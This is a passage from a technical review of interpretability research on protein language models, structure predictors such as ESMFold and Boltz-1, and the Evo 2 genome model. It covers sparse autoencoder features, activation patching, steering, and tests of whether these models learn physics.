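Feature 939 in the fourth layer shows how a feature gets its label. The encoder scores every residue in every protein for this feature, and Simon and Zou divided the scores by the highest one they found to scale them from 0 to 1. In the proteins with the highest scores, the feature activates on a single residue, which helps bind a metal ion and is always at the same position in a Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes.

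Swiss-Prot marks the Nudix box in all of these proteins except one (accession number B2GFH1), so the scoring rule counts that protein as a false alarm. But its sequence around the active residue looks much like the labelled motifs, and InterPro, a separate database of protein families, records a Nudix motif somewhere in the protein. The feature probably detected a real Nudix box that Swiss-Prot had not labelled.

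This is a useful way to find gaps in a database, but it didn't reveal new biology, because InterPro already had the motif. Simon and Zou also found a feature that may mark where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Swiss-Prot lists no binding sites for most of these enzymes, so this finding goes further than the motif, but it still needs to be tested by experiment.

Across the layers, fewer than 20% of features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Simon and Zou had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a sample of 1,200 features, both matched and unmatched. For each feature, Claude received the database entries of about 40 proteins on which the feature's activity varied, along with the positions and identities of the residues where it was active. Claude then used its description and the database entries of new proteins to predict how strongly each would activate the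 feature. The median correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.72.

This test is easier than it may appear, because Claude predicted only the highest activity in each protein, not which residues would be active. A description that names the right family can therefore score well even if it misidentifies the motif. The sample also left out features for which too few strongly activating proteins were found. But the accuracy of a description correlated only weakly with how well the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept (r = 0.11), so the language model was doing more than repeating existing labels.

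### Steering without readable output

To test whether ESM-2 uses its features, Simon and Zou chose a pattern from collagen, the main protein of connective tissue, which has a glycine at every third position. Three features respond to this pattern. The researchers gave ESM-2 the sequence M-G-P-P-?-P-P, in which G is glycine and the question mark is a hidden residue three places later. When they strengthened one of these features at the visible glycine alone, the predicted probability of glycine rose at the hidden position too. In longer sequences, the effect continued over several repeats and weakened with distance. Features for glycine in general changed predictions only at the position where the researchers intervened.

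The comparison with ordinary glycine features makes this test convincing, but the pattern it tests is very simple. Strengthening a feature for an enzyme's active site would change the predicted amino acids, but judging whether the new protein still worked would require a laboratory or another model.

### Features for protein families

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained TopK autoencoders on a larger ESM-2 with 650 million parameters. They found many features more specific than a textbook category. For example, there were separate features for the start of an alpha helix (a common spiral structure), for buried helices and for helices of a certain length, rather than one feature for all alpha helices.

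Many features responded strongly to only one protein family. One marks the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, and hardly responds to similar helices in other proteins. These family-specific features were most common in the early and middle layers. Their number rose when the SAE had a larger dictionary or was limited to fewer active features at a time, so what an SAE finds depends partly on its settings. The family-specific features also fit the evidence that ESM-2 has memorized evolutionary patterns, since a model that had learned general rules of folding would have less need to represent similar helices differently in each family.

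A feature that seems to recognise a protein family may only reflect amino acid proportions, which tend to be similar within a family. *Disentangling Protein Family Signals in Protein Language Models* shuffled the residues within proteins from six families, which destroys every motif but keeps the proportions. In four models, including ESM-2, the shuffled proteins resembled their own family about as closely as the real ones did. The study compared whole activations, not SAE features. A feature active only on one particular helix is hard to explain by proportions, but researchers should repeat the shuffling test on features active along most of a protein before concluding that the model recognises a family.

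Adams and colleagues also fitted linear probes to the SAE features instead of the raw activations. These probes predicted a protein's melting temperature, its location in the cell and its production in hamster cells about as well as probes on the activations did, and they predicted secondary structure better in most layers. They also let a biologist examine the features with the largest weights. Adams and colleagues recognised known determinants of heat stability and location among these features, and suggested that the ones they couldn't identify may point to unknown mechanisms.

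In *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) also found features with a biological meaning. They see a modest practical use for this work. Knowing what a model encodes could help biologists choose the right one for a task, according to MIT's *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*. Gujral expects new biological discoveries only once the models are much more powerful.

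### Circuits for contacts and function

Activation patching needs matched inputs. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues found them by varying how much of a protein is hidden from ESM-2. When most of the protein is hidden except two segments that touch, the model fails to predict the contacts between them, but revealing a few more residues next to the segments makes it abruptly succeed. Two extra residues raised the contact score from 0.02 to 0.58 in the enzyme MetXA, and four raised it from 0.06 to 0.86 in another enzyme, TOP2.

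The researchers ran the model with the extra residues visible and overwrote one SAE feature at one position at a time with its value from the other run. They ranked about 13 million combinations of feature and position by how much this lowered the contact score. When they kept only the top 0.022% of combinations for MetXA and 0.015% for TOP2, and overwrote the rest, the model retained 70% of the contact score.

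In layer 4, many of the important features detect short motifs. One is active two residues before an isoleucine, and in MetXA it became active only when the researchers revealed that isoleucine. In later layers, some features respond to whole domains, and further interventions confirmed that these depend on the motif features. Of 23 features the researchers had linked to a domain, 18 separated proteins with that domain from others almost perfectly. ESM-2 seems to recognise a familiar domain from a few motifs and use that to predict the contacts.

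Some of the results fit this account less well. In layer 8 of MetXA, switching off the feature for the protein's own domain removed 9.5% of the part of the score that the SAE could account for, while switching off features for unrelated domains removed 38%. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model compares related folds. It could equally be that the labels are too narrow and the features respond to something all these domains share. The SAE's reconstruction error also carries much of the signal. In layer 8 of TOP2, the error alone kept the score at about the required level, so the researchers had to leave that layer out. The study also covered only two proteins, which were chosen because they showed the switch clearly.

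Transcoders can cover more proteins. In *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) replaced the MLPs of the smallest ESM-2 model with cross-layer transcoders. They tested the resulting model on recognising protein families and on predicting how mutations change a protein's measured function, then searched for the smallest set of features that still did each task reasonably well.

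| Task and measure | Original ESM-2 | Cross-layer transcoder | One transcoder per layer | Small circuit from the cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein family (F1) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Effect of mutations (rank correlation) | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The small circuits contain 150 to 170 features on average, less than 1% of the total. Cross-layer transcoders had a large advantage on families and a slight one on mutations. As in work on text, the researchers kept the attention outputs from the original run, because performance dropped substantially when they rebuilt those as well. This leaves attention unexplained, which is an important gap for proteins. The review *From conservation scores to language models* reports that in some attention heads of protein models, up to 63% of the strong links connect residues that are close together in the folded protein,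 compared with 1.3% by chance. Those links don't prove that the model relies on structure, and a circuit that reuses the original attention outputs can't show whether it does.

Tsui and colleagues also used the circuits to design protein variants, which scored better than variants made by steering with the difference between averages. That simpler method had done better in language models. The researchers think it does worse here because the measured variants are few and differ from the natural protein by only one or two mutations. A neural network scored the new variants, and no laboratory made them. The network had the same design as those used to help select the circuits, so they could all share the same errors. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* has since extended the circuit method to ProGen3, a model that generates proteins.

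### The bias towards known biology

Scoring features against annotations favors those that match existing knowledge. A feature for an undiscovered motif looks the same as a meaningless one because neither matches any annotation. In InterPLM, this bias also affected the choice of autoencoder, before the features were scored. Simon and Zou trained 20 autoencoders per layer and kept the one whose best features agreed most closely with Swiss-Prot, so they could have discarded one that was better at unknown motifs. Having a language model write the descriptions doesn't remove the bias, since the model works from the same database entries.

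Researchers can describe features geometrically without relying on curators' annotations. Simon and Zou used structures predicted by AlphaFold to compare a feature's activity in residues close in space to the residue where it peaks with its activity in residues close to that residue along the chain. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* also describes ESM-2 features by geometry. Such labels are available wherever there is a structure, but they show where a feature is active, not what the residues do.

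Hou, Liu and Shen (2025), in *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, instead changed the autoencoder's training by adding a "smoothness" penalty, which is low when at least one nearby residue has similar feature activity. They added it because functional motifs usually extend over several residues. Of MotifAE's 40,960 features, 6,421 were active on coherent stretches of 5 to 30 residues, and the researchers computed the typical sequence of each without consulting any database. ELM, the standard database of short motifs, contains only about 350 because establishing one takes slow laboratory work.

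They still had to use known motifs to test whether the penalty helped. For each of 270 motifs in ELM, they took the best-matching feature and measured how often it scored a residue inside the motif higher than one outside. The median was 0.88, compared with 0.80 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.5 for chance. Picking the best of 40,960 features inflates both medians, but it doesn't obviously inflate the difference between them. The result makes it more likely that some of the other coherent features are real motifs, but it doesn't show which ones. A drawback of the penalty is that it discourages features that are active on one residue at a time, such as InterPLM's Nudix feature.

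Measured effects of mutations provide a check that depends much less on curated labels. In deep mutational scanning, biologists make thousands of variants of a protein and measure how well each one works. If a feature marks residues that matter, mutating those residues should do more harm. Across 177 such datasets, the activity of the best MotifAE feature had a median correlation of 0.41 with the importance of each residue, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary autoencoder. The best feature was chosen separately for each dataset, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The median of 0.36 for a single feature used across the datasets is more persuasive.

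Hou and colleagues then used stability measurements for 70% of a set of 412 protein domains to select 1,404 features. On the remaining domains, which shared less than 30% of their sequence with the first group, predictions from these features alone had a median correlation of 0.61 with measured stability, compared with 0.43 for the full ESM-2 on the whole set. Some of the gain must come from using stability data to select the features, but it carried over to unfamiliar proteins, so the features do seem related to stability. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* needed no mutation data for training. It found that variants lost more function when they silenced a feature at more positions, though it used only features that matched known annotations.

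Unlabelled features can also lead to specific predictions. In *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, Murakami, Hashidate and Matsunaga (2026) trained ESM-2 further on 522 nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, with known melting temperatures. The autoencoder's features pointed to residues that biochemists already knew to be stabilising and to others that nobody had characterised. Physics simulations supported some of the new candidates. This is better evidence than a database match because the simulations don't use the features. The next step is to make the mutated nanobodies and test how well they withstand heat.

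Another way to check features is to see whether different models share them. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* found that 78% of features had a counterpart in both ESM-2 and ESM-3, a later model that also takes in structures, compared with 14.2% when the pairing was random. This is reassuring, given the low agreement between some transcoders trained on the same language model, because it makes the features less likely to be accidents of one training run. However, two models can still learn the same quirk of the sequence databases.

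### ESMC and its machine-written descriptions

In May 2026, Biohub (2026), a non-profit biomedical research organisation, released ESMC, a successor to ESM-2 trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. It also released ESMFold2, which predicts structures, and the ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins arranged by the relationships ESMC has learned. For interpretability, Biohub's accompanying code page, *A world model of protein biology*, provides autoencoders for several sizes of ESMC, at different layers and levels of detail. The autoencoder used for the Atlas has 16,384 features, of which 64 can be active at once, and takes its activations from layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter version.

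An automated pipeline of AI agents described every feature of that autoencoder in plain language by relating each feature to protein database records. This saves biologists a lot of work, but the descriptions have the same bias as InterPLM's.

Biohub's code page gives no accuracy measure for the feature descriptions comparable to InterPLM's correlation of 0.72, and refers to a preprint for the analysis of the autoencoder. The announcement reports laboratory tests of proteins that Biohub's researchers designed with ESMFold2 to bind to five targets in cancer and immunology. Of the compact designs, 36% to 88% worked, as did 15% to 29% of those derived from antibodies. These are good results for a design tool, but they are not evidence that the feature descriptions are accurate.

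Biohub released the model, the autoencoders and the descriptions openly, so other researchers can test the descriptions. They could take proteins that curators annotate after May 2026, whose annotations the agents can't have looked up, and check whether the descriptions predict which residues each feature is active at.

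## Protein structure predictors: interpreting pairs of residues

ESM-2 takes a string of amino acids as input, and its training doesn't require it to compute the shape the string folds into. ESMFold computes that shape by passing ESM-2's activations through 48 blocks, called the folding trunk, and then through a structure module that produces coordinates. OpenFold, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold2, and Boltz-1, an open model similar to AlphaFold3, have similar trunks. A trunk is harder to interpret than ESM-2 because most of its activations belong to pairs of residues rather than to single residues.

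### Two tracks and the pathways between them

The trunk has a sequence track, with one vector sᵢ for each residue i, and a pair track (the pair representation), with one vector zᵢⱼ for each pair of residues i and j. For a protein of 300 residues, the 90,000 pair vectors at each block of ESMFold contain about 11.5 million numbers. That is 37.5 times as many numbers as the 300 sequence vectors contain, and the ratio doubles to 75 for a protein twice as long.

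Each block of ESMFold first updates the sequence track by attention, with the score

⟨qᵢ, kⱼ⟩/√d + β(zᵢⱼ).

The first term is the ordinary attention score. The second, β, is a learned formula that turns the pair vector into a single number, so the pair track influences which residues exchange information. The block then updates the pair track from the sequence track, using

[uᵢ ⊙ vⱼ ; uᵢ − vⱼ],

where u and v are weighted versions of the sequence vectors, ⊙ multiplies them number by number, and the semicolon joins the two results into one list.

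Next comes the triangular update, which adjusts each pair by looking at every third residue k. Without the scaling steps, one version of it has the form

zᵢⱼ ← zᵢⱼ + Σₖ aᵢₖ ⊙ bⱼₖ,

where the model computes a and b from the pair vectors for (i, k) and (j, k). The reason for this design is geometric: if i and j are both close to k, they can't be far from each other. For 300 residues the sum runs over 27 million combinations. Attention in a language model relates two tokens at a time and has no counterpart to this step.

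The three models differ in their inputs and in how their sequence and pair tracks exchange information. ESMFold starts from ESM-2's activations, and its pair vectors initially contain only the residues' relative positions in the chain. OpenFold and Boltz-1 take in a multiple sequence alignment, a table of related proteins lined up residue by residue. *A Model-Centric Review of Deep Learning for Protein Design* (2025) explains that AlphaFold2's initial pair vectors also include information from this alignment and, where available, from known structures of related proteins. In ESMFold and OpenFold, information flows in both directions between the tracks in every block. In Boltz-1, the sequence track updates the pair track only in the first four blocks, and after that information flows only from the pair track to the sequence track.

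OpenFold and Boltz-1, like ESMFold, can run the trunk several times. OpenFold feeds the two tracks and the predicted structure back in before each new pass, whereas Boltz-1 feeds back only the tracks and predicts the structure after the last pass.

### Which blocks determine a helix or a hairpin

Lu and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the trunk a stretch of protein takes on one shape rather than another. They studied two common shapes, the alpha helix and the beta hairpin, which is two side-by-side strands that run in opposite directions and are joined by a short loop. Half of their 200 target proteins were helical and half had hairpins. For each target region of 15 to 20 residues, they took about ten donor proteins with the other shape, ran donor and target through the model, and copied the donor's activations into the target's run. This gave about 10,000 experiments.

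Copying both tracks at all 48 blocks produced the donor's shape in the target in about 40% of the experiments. Copying activations inside ESM-2 or the structure module worked much less often, so the trunk largely determines the shape. In the other 60% of the experiments, even copying both tracks at every block didn't override the surrounding protein, which still had its own activations.

Lu and colleagues then took the roughly 4,000 successful cases and patched one track at one block at a time. Sequence patches worked in blocks 0 to 7, peaking at about 40% of cases at block 0, and rarely worked in later blocks. Because only successful cases were retested, that peak is only about one in six of the original experiments. Pair patches began to work at about block 25 and worked best near block 35, where they succeeded in about 22% of cases in ESMFold.

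Further interventions showed how information moves between the tracks. After a sequence patch at block 0, the pair vectors came to resemble the donor's within about ten blocks. This didn't happen when the researchers froze the sequence-to-pair pathway during those blocks. Removing the pathway early reduced hairpin formation almost to zero, while removing it after block 12 made no difference. Donor pair vectors inserted at block 0 drifted back towards the target's because later updates from the sequence track overwrote them.

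In Boltz-1, unlike the other two models, pair patches worked across nearly the whole trunk. This is expected, because its sequence track stops writing to the pair track after four blocks. The timing of the two stages therefore depends partly on how the tracks are connected, although the order was the same in all three models.

Patching pairs also requires choosing which pairs belong to a region, a choice that doesn't come up in text. Lu and colleagues normally replaced only pairs with both residues inside the region. For a region of 20 residues in a protein of 300, that is 400 vectors. Including pairs with one residue inside and one outside would raise the total to 11,600. With this larger set, patches stayed effective to the end of the trunk. With the smaller set, late patches were less effective because too few blocks remained for the new shape to adjust to its surroundings. A map of where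 the model determines a structure can therefore change with the set of pairs the researcher copies.

### Charge and distance inside the trunk

Lu and colleagues looked at electric charge to find out what the early blocks pass on, since opposite charges on facing strands help hold natural hairpins together. They subtracted the average sequence vector of negatively charged residues from that of positively charged ones to get a charge direction. In about 500 cases per model, they then steered one of two neighbouring helices towards positive charge and the other towards negative. Steering in the early blocks produced hairpins in all three models.

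Steering can distort a protein in many ways, so the controls are stronger evidence than the hairpins. When the researchers gave both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge, the strands moved apart by about 10 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a metre). Opposite charges brought helices closer together. A random disturbance would be unlikely to produce both effects. On small proteins, the distance changed smoothly with the strength of the steering. The effect was smallest in Boltz-1, where the sequence track has the least opportunity to influence the pairs.

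To study the late blocks, Lu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the distance between two residues from their pair vector. The probes' R², the share of the variation in distance they accounted for, was low at block 0 and reached about 0.9 in all three models. The team then steered pairs on opposite strands towards 5.5 Å, the typical spacing in a hairpin, and hairpins formed again, most often when they steered the middle-to-late blocks. This evidence is weaker than the charge result because they shifted the activations by 20 standard deviations, compared with 3 for charge, and activations that far from normal may have effects unrelated to distance.

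The high R² in the last blocks is also less surprising than it looks, because these models are trained directly on distances. AlphaFold2's training, for example, penalizes errors in the distances between residues. A more informative result is that later parts of the model use the pair vectors as distances. Multiplying all pair vectors by a factor between 0 and 2 just before the structure module made the predicted protein contract or expand. In ESMFold, the average distance changed by about 15 Å across that range. Scaling the sequence vectors in the same way changed almost nothing.

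The last of these experiments moved activations between models. Lu and colleagues ran the same proteins through two models and fitted a linear map from one model's pair vectors to the other's. The map could only rescale and rotate the vectors, which makes it harder to fit a false match. From the middle blocks onwards, the map accounted for about 90% of the variation between OpenFold and ESMFold and about 75% between Boltz-1 and ESMFold. The fit disappeared when they shuffled the pairs.

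Translated pair vectors could also replace a model's own. Patches from another model peaked at between 5% and 17%, depending on the models, and worked only in the late blocks. Some agreement is expected because all three models are trained to predict experimentally determined structures and have to arrive at the same distances. Still, researchers could translate a direction found in one model into another and test it there, instead of starting again with each new structure predictor.

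### Separate dictionaries for residues and pairs

To look beyond charge and distance, Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five blocks spread across ESMFold's trunk, with separate dictionaries for the sequence and pair tracks. The sequence dictionaries had 8,192 features and were trained on 95 million activations from 500,000 proteins. The pair dictionaries had 4,096 features and were trained on 4.8 million activations from 967 proteins, so they may lack features for relations that occur only in rare folds.

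To measure what the trunk adds to ESM-2, Liu and colleagues fitted one probe to ESM-2's final activations and another to those activations plus the trunk's features. They scored each probe by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example, such as two residues in contact, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

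| Property | ESM-2 alone | With trunk features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two residues in contact | 0.636 | 0.954 | 0.318 |
| Two strands continue their pairing | 0.644 | 0.853 | 0.209 |
| Two strands run parallel or antiparallel | 0.873 | 0.959 | 0.086 |
| Residue binds metal | 0.978 | 0.992 | 0.014 |
| Residue is in an active site | 0.978 | 0.984 | 0.006 |
| Residue is buried | 0.827 | 0.827 | 0.000 |

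Adding shuffled trunk features changed the scores by no more than 0.010, and only the gains for relations between residues are clearly larger than that. ESM-2's strong performance on single residues doesn't fully explain this, because its burial predictions had plenty of room for improvement and the trunk features didn't improve them. Strand direction is the most convincing case, because parallel and antiparallel pairs are almost equally far apart and distance alone scored 0.511. The features must therefore contain information about how the strands are arranged.

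The gain for contacts probably overstates what the trunk adds to ESM-2 as a whole, because the first probe used only one layer's residue vectors. Some attention heads in protein language models also link residues that touch, so a probe that included attention scores would be a stronger baseline.

The two studies disagree on how well a linear formula can predict distance. Liu and colleagues got an R² of 0.67 from ESMFold's last pair vectors and 0.69 from the autoencoder's features, well below Lu and colleagues' 0.9. The studies used different proteins and sampled the pairs differently, which may explain the gap. In both, distance was far easier to predict from pairs than from single residues. The autoencoder preserved the distance information but may have split this continuous quantity into ranges, as one would expect from a sparse dictionary. Some features have labels such as "long-range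 ~10 Å proximity", and others have labels that mention 12 Å.

### Naming a relation

Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt to label the pair features with a language model. For each feature, they gave the model the typical distance between the two residues, their separation along the chain, their surroundings and a few examples. They asked what the feature encoded and allowed non-geometric answers, including that it had no consistent pattern. Among the features they could classify as either geometric or sequence-based, 91% of the pair features were geometric, compared with 57% of those in the sequence track.

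The researchers also swapped the two tracks' prompts. After the swap, 99% of the pair features were labeled geometric, so the new prompt hadn't caused the original result. The share in the sequence track fell to 32%, which means the labels there depend a good deal on the prompt.

A better test used the labels to predict something measurable. Features whose labels mentioned beta strands identified paired strands with an AUROC of 0.938 and contacts within a helix with 0.839. Features whose labels mentioned helices scored 0.737 on paired strands and 0.989 on helix contacts. Random groups of features scored below 0.7 on both. The labels therefore carry information about geometry, at least for these two familiar structures.

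Liu and colleagues also found a problem that applies to any protein model. A feature can seem to detect a functional site when it only detects an amino acid that is common there. The feature that seemed best at detecting sites where sugars attach scored 0.950, but 0.563 when they compared only residues of the same type. When they chose features by this stricter comparison, they found another that scored 0.782. Researchers could add this check to the database matching they use for ESM-2.

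### Tracing features across the tracks

Circuit tracing as practised on language models would leave out the exchange between the two tracks, because it holds the movement of information between units fixed. Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients instead, which follow the influence of one feature on another through the whole calculation, including the triangular updates. Starting with every upstream feature at zero, they raised all of them in proportion to their actual strengths and added up how sensitive the downstream feature was along the way:

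E(a→b) = hₐ ∫₀¹ ∂g_b(αh)/∂hₐ dα.

Here h contains the strengths of the upstream features, g_b is the strength of downstream feature b, and α goes from 0 to 1. Upstream and downstream features can be in different tracks. About a third of the influence on pair features came from the sequence track, while only about 6% of the influence on sequence features came from the pair track. This fits the early transfer from sequence to pairs that Lu and colleagues found by patching.

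Liu and colleagues tested these connections by switching off upstream features and measuring the change downstream. In the sequence track, the change was 56.6 times as large as that from an arbitrary edit of the same size, but only 1.42 times as large as that from an edit that also pointed equally strongly towards the downstream feature. It exceeded this second control in 62% of cases. For pair features, the change was 1.64 times as large as the second control and exceeded it in 88% of cases. These tests covered connections within each track, so the gradients are the only evidence for connections between tracks.

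Liu and colleagues also used a list of keywords to check the connections against textbook biochemistry, and 75% of those from sequence to pairs passed. For example, a connection from leucine to a long-range contact passes because leucine tends to be buried inside proteins. The rules are generous, so 75% is hard to interpret without the pass rate for randomly paired features. The rejections are no more reliable, since some connections failed only because the list had no entry for a local structure that affects a distant contact.

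### One dictionary for both tracks

Separate dictionaries can't show that a residue feature and a pair feature stand for the same thing. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) instead trained one dictionary to rebuild both the residue and pair tracks of Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1. Before training it, they compressed the pair vectors into a summary of how each residue relates to the others. They argue that standard autoencoders "do not transfer cleanly" to pair representations, because the number of feature activations grows with the square of the sequence length and a concept may be spread over both tracks.

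Migliorini and colleagues found that, at the best layer, 29.1% of the database concepts they tested had a well-matching feature, compared with 0.8% for the neurons of ESM-2. ESM-2's autoencoder features would have been a fairer comparison, since its neurons are known to match few concepts. A small set of 291 features accounted for about half of the variation in how strongly Boltz-2 predicts that drugs and other small molecules will bind. The most influential features were mostly active on those molecules, for which databases have few annotations, so the researchers couldn't interpret them.

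The shared dictionary has a cost that follows from its algebra. It rebuilds each pair vector as a contribution from one residue plus a contribution from the other, so for any four residues

ẑ(10, 50) + ẑ(20, 80) = ẑ(10, 80) + ẑ(20, 50).

Suppose residue 10 touches 50 and residue 20 touches 80, but 10 is far from 80 and 20 is far from 50. For a number to be 1 for contact and 0 otherwise, 1 + 1 would have to equal 0 + 0. The shared dictionary is convenient for finding properties of residues, but it can't faithfully represent which residues touch. Researchers need features of the pairs themselves to represent contacts.

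Overall, the tools for language models carried over to folding trunks better than the difference in architecture would suggest. To use probes, patching and steering, researchers had to decide little more than which pairs to change, and the standard autoencoder worked on both tracks. They had to build new methods for describing a relation between two residues and for tracing influence from one track to the other, and these methods are the least well tested.

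### Whether recognisable chemistry amounts to physics

A model that brings opposite charges together may have learned some physics, or it may have only absorbed an association from known structures, since natural hairpins often have opposite charges on facing strands. In either case, it would respond to steering in much the same way. The smooth response doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a statistical association can be smooth too. Under Coulomb's law, the force between charges also falls with the square of the distance, but the steering experiments didn't test for this.

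Physically implausible inputs are a better test, because predictions based on the physical law then differ from those based on patterns in the training data. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, used such inputs to test four models that predict the structure of a protein together with a small molecule bound to it: AlphaFold3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the negatively charged molecule ATP in a positively charged pocket. They changed the 11 residues that hold ATP in place and compared the models' predictions with physics simulations.

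When they replaced all 11 residues with glycine, which removes the side chains that bind ATP, all four models still placed ATP in the pocket as before. This is only limited evidence against the models, because ATP still spent 42% of the time bound in the simulations, compared with 61% for the natural protein. The other changes are stronger evidence, because the simulated ATP never stayed bound when bulky phenylalanines filled the pocket or when the replacement residues had the opposite character. The models still tended to place ATP in the pocket, and several predictions had overlapping atoms.

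Masters and colleagues repeated the changes on 285 protein complexes with AlphaFold3. Whichever change they made, more than half of the small molecules that the model had originally placed correctly stayed where they were. Even among the complexes with confidence scores above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the original position after the change.

The researchers also replaced ATP's negative phosphates with positively charged groups. Once the molecule had three positive charges, AlphaFold3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket, while the other two models hardly changed their predictions. In the simulations, the molecule didn't bind at any of the positive charges tested. Boltz-1 is also one of the models in which Lu and colleagues successfully steered charge. A model can evidently represent charge and use it to shape a hairpin, but still give it less weight than physics requires in a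 familiar binding pocket.

A likely reason, according to Masters and colleagues, is that a search for related proteins will probably return the same alignment after a few mutations, so most of the model's input doesn't change. Their test therefore shows how strongly the models depend on evolutionary evidence, but the models might use chemistry more if that evidence were missing. Models can also be too sensitive to small changes. *On the Robustness of AlphaFold* (2023) found proteins for which changing five residues out of hundreds or more gave a very different predicted structure.

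Learning the physics of folding could also mean learning how a chain moves into its final shape. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022), in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, extracted intermediate structures from eight prediction programs for 170 proteins. They used these structures to predict whether each protein folds in one step or through an intermediate. RoseTTAFold did best, with an AUROC of 0.675, but chain length alone gave 0.739. AlphaFold2, for which they had only one trajectory per protein, did about as well as RoseTTAFold.

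Nobody trained these programs to reproduce folding pathways, so the failure is weak evidence about whether they can judge a finished structure. But it is a reason not to read the trunk's blocks as moments in time. Lu and colleagues note that earlier computer simulations of hairpin folding also suggested an early and a late stage, but the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Some evidence points the other way. *A perspective on protein structure prediction using quantum computers* (2023) describes the hypothesis that AlphaFold2 has learned an approximate energy function, a score for how stable each shape is, and uses the alignment to find a good starting point. On this view, the score can also rank candidate structures by accuracy. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) shrank and slightly smoothed the weights of OpenFold's trunk,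 and the predicted structures broke down. For ubiquitin, a small, well-studied protein, contacts broke in the order of stability known from experiments. Random changes of the same size destroyed the structure.

This is suggestive, but ubiquitin was the only clear success among three proteins. The second, KaiB, switches between two folds, and the method didn't recover the one that AlphaFold2 normally misses. For the third, which has no fixed shape, five versions of the model gave five different answers. Also, more than 99% of the change to the weights was shrinking, so the experiment mostly shows which contacts survive when the trunk's influence weakens. Those could be the contacts with the strongest evolutionary support. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (2024) reports that AlphaFold is generally weak on proteins that switch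 folds, and a model with a good energy function should do better on them.

Structure predictors can get even basic geometry wrong. According to *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026), AlphaFold3 produces no physically valid structure for 26% of the targets in CASP15, a round of the field's regular prediction contest. In a valid structure, among other requirements, atoms don't overlap. Developers now add such constraints from outside the models, which would be unnecessary if the models had learned them reliably.

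On this evidence, the models have learned associations between chemistry and shape that work well for natural proteins, but nobody has shown that they apply general physical laws. Studies of the models' internals still cover too little to settle whether they do. Lu and colleagues looked at motifs of 12 to 25 residues, and contacts between distant parts of a protein may work differently. Many of their patched structures had low confidence scores, and some had broken chains or overlapping atoms. They also switched off repeated passes through the model. Their own comparison supports this for proteins under 100 residues, but predictions for longer proteins kept changing, and the target proteins in their patching experiments had 100 to 400 residues. Liu and colleagues found that the number of passes makes little difference, but this finding covers only the sequence track.

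The next experiment could combine the two lines of work by running the altered CDK2 through Boltz-1 and probing the trunk for charge. If the pair vectors around the pocket reflect the new residues, the error arises later, when the model places the atoms. If they don't, the alignment has probably outweighed the mutations, and developers would know to change how the model uses the alignment. The experiment would need little computing, since Lu and colleagues' study of three models took two to three weeks on one workstation with two graphics processors.

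## Evo 2: a genome model built largely on convolutions

Evo 2 has one activation for each letter of DNA, much as a language model has one for each token, unlike ESMFold, which represents pairs of residues. But Evo 2's convolutions make it harder to interpret because they leave researchers few attention scores to inspect.

### Predicting the next letter

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, developed Evo 2 with partners that included Goodfire. The model takes in a stretch of DNA and gives a probability for each letter that could come next. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe it in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, a preprint from February 2025 that became a *Nature* paper in March 2026, according to AZoLifeSciences' *Evo 2 AI Model Learns Patterns Across DNA of Life* (2026). The larger of the two main versions has 40 billion parameters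 and trained on 9.3 trillion letters, without any labels for genes or other elements. Training minimises

L = −(1/Z) Σₜ wₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the letter at position t and Z is the sum of the weights wₜ. The weight is 0.1 in repetitive DNA and 1 elsewhere, so the model gains little from predicting the repeats that fill much of the human genome.

ESM-2 uses the context on both sides of a gap, but Evo 2 uses only the letters that come before. So if the evidence that a gene has begun lies inside the gene, a feature for gene starts can't become active until some letters after the start.

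### What replaces attention scores

Evo 2's convolutional layers descend from an operator called Hyena, and *EvoSNR-Prom* gives the formula for the version in the first Evo model. With a single round of filtering, it is

yₜ = gₜ Σ_{k ≤ t} hₜ₋ₖ vₖ,

where h is the learned filter and the layer computes g and v from its input. The contribution of letter k to letter t is therefore gₜ hₜ₋ₖ vₖ, which looks like a substitute for an attention score. But there is a separate contribution for each of the 4,096 numbers in an activation of the 7-billion-parameter model, whereas one of its attention layers has 32 sets of scores. The contributions can also be negative and don't add up to 1, so nobody can read them as shares of attention.

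Researchers can instead change the letter at position i and measure how much the model's predictions at position j change. This works for any architecture, including ESM-2's. Brixi and colleagues used it to test Evo 2's memory. They placed a random sequence of 100 letters in up to a million letters of random DNA, repeated it at the end, and changed the letters of the first copy. The predictions for the second copy changed accordingly, so information had passed from the first copy to the second, but the test doesn't show which layers carried it.

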